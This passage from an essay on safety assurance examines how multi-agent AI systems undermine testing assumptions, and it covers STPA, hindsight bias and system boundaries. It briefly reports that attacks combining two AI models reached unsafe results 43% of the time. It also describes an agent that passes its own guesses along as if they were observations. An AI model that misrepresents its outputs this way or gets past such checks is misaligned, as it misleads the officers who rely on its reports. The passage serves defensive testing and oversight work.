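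Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. For the seventh, about tests of the parts, they say that both conditions it depends on fail. An agent inside a group receives another agent's output instead of the inputs that testers gave it, so it may not behave as it did in its test. And testers cannot work out the behavior of the whole from the connections between agents, because those connections form while the system runs. For example, testing three agents separately would not reveal that their plans for supply, strikes and intelligence gathering, each sound on its own, were based on different positions for the same forces.

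Richard's group reached these conclusions by comparing test methods with the properties of agents. It did not test any systems itself, and classified programs may have solutions it could not see. It cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models, while attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. This supports the concern about combinations, although the models were not working together in a command system.

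Testing the whole group of agents may not solve the problem either. In seven of ten recently proposed designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers therefore have to run the same task many times to measure how much the results vary before they can say a change made a difference.

The fifth assumption, that results remain valid until somebody declares a change, can fail without anyone noticing. For example, an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one officer to the next may include its own guesses without distinguishing them from observations. Nobody orders a new test because the software version is the same.

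Richard's group thinks testers can still support narrower claims. They might show that an agent is reliable in one defined role, or that software checks the agent's most serious actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system and compare it with the version in use on a sample of live inputs. The group recommends giving each remaining uncertainty an expiry date and a named person responsible for it. It did not assess how to restore the eighth assumption, about human supervision, because that requires experiments with operators. Until somebody runs those experiments, having an operator present is not evidence that the operator can stop a mistake.

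### Hindsight, blind spots and boundaries

A skeptic might object that anyone can blame an assumption after an accident. In Zave and Jackson's formula, this is true by logic alone. If S and K together guarantee R, and the machine meets S but R is not met, K must contain a false statement. Finding one after an accident therefore proves little about the investigator's method. People also misjudge what they could have known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had learned how an event turned out thought it had been more predictable than did people who had not.

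The fair test is whether analysts identify the assumption before the accident, as they reportedly did with the Rolls-Royce engine controls. Even then, it matters how many other assumptions they listed. Suppose a team lists 200, of which five will eventually fail, and has time to check 20. If it chooses at random, it will check on average:

**5 × 20 ÷ 200 = 0.5 of the assumptions that will fail**

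A long list is therefore of little use without a good way to choose from it. STPA helps by linking each item to a loss, and a leading indicator can make a check take little enough effort to run all the time. But the published comparisons cover what STPA found much more fully than how many of its warnings turned out not to be useful.

The objection that analysts share the designers' blind spots is harder to answer. In STPA, analysts are prompted to consider a command that comes too late, but they still have to imagine a situation in which the delay matters. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend teams from several disciplines whose members are comfortable discovering gaps in their own knowledge. Companies can also include operators, who know how people really do the work, just as manufacturers can include airline pilots in simulator tests. None of these people can foresee every situation, so companies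 also need tests that don't depend on guessing correctly what might go wrong. Running Ariane 5's navigation software with the real trajectory would have been such a test, but nobody did it. Monitoring in service can catch some of the remaining problems, but only after the system has begun to affect people.

The last objection is that analysts can always draw a system's boundary wider. A robotaxi depends on traffic lights, which depend on a power grid, which depends on the weather and on state regulation. Leveson and Thomas suggest including the parts that the designers have some control over, though the losses may still fall on people outside the boundary. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind but can control the release of radioactive material.

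Companies could abuse this rule by claiming to control very little. A robotaxi company might call a delayed ambulance the city's problem, even though the company decides how many people answer its emergency hotline. A city controls different things, including its dispatchers' procedures, so it needs its own analysis. Analysts should record anything left outside the boundary as an assumption, along with a sign that would show the assumption was failing. They can stop widening the boundary when more detail would not change anybody's decision. For example, they need to know how many cars would face dark traffic signals if a substation caught fire, but not why it might catch fire.
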